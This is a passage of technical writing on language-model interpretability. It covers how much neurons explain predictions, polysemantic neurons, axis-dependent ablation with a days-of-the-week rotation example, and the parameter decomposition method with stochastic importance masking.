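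In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed on each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons. Readable neurons would make each contribution easier to interpret, but in a larger model a researcher would have to combine more contributions to explain each prediction, and would have less reason to credit it to any single neuron.

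It is also unclear how much of a neuron's effect can be captured by describing its strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng, in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest activations account for very little of a neuron's causal effect, and that weaker activations often come from quite different inputs. Tigges and colleagues found that most of the influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The results may differ because of the models studied or because of what counts as "highest". The top 3% of activations can matter a great deal even if the top few examples, which researchers usually look at, hardly matter.

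A neuron's output can explain why it responds to inputs that seem unrelated. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for questions about password-cracking software and about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" to the residual stream for both, once for a program called John the Ripper and once for the evangelist. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can therefore have a simple effect and still take part in many behaviours, which is a reason not to credit it with any particular one.

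### Dividing the weights instead

Some mechanisms don't correspond to neurons or single directions. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, an interview with the researcher Lee Sharkey, gives the example of networks that represent the days of the week as points around a circle in a plane, so that moving to the next day is a rotation.

The effect of ablating one direction in such a plane depends on which direction is removed. If Monday lies on the horizontal axis and a researcher removes the vertical one, Tuesday lands on the same point as Sunday, Wednesday on Saturday, and Thursday on Friday. The researcher might conclude that the vertical direction distinguishes Tuesday from Sunday. With the axes turned by one day, removing the new vertical direction would merge Monday with Wednesday instead. The researcher chooses the axes, whereas the plane and the rotation are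 real parts of the mechanism.

Parameter decomposition avoids choosing directions in advance by splitting up the network's weights. Goodfire published *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* in June 2025 and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026. In the 2025 method, by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, each weight matrix is a sum of very simple matrices. For each input, a small trained network gives every piece $c$ an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1, and the method multiplies the piece by

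$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays as it is, and a piece with an importance of 0 shrinks by a random amount. Training looks for pieces and importances that leave the output unchanged while marking as few pieces as possible as important.

The method thus uses ablation to help define its units, and it ablates many of them together. This helps with OR pairs, which single removals miss. Random shrinking will often weaken both pieces of a pair at once and damage the output, so training has to mark at least one of them as important. The marked pieces are then sufficient for the output across many partial ablations of the rest, which is stronger evidence than a single test with everything else set to zero.

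The method still can't determine which of two exact duplicates to credit, because marking either one satisfies the training objective equally well. The choice could differ between training runs.
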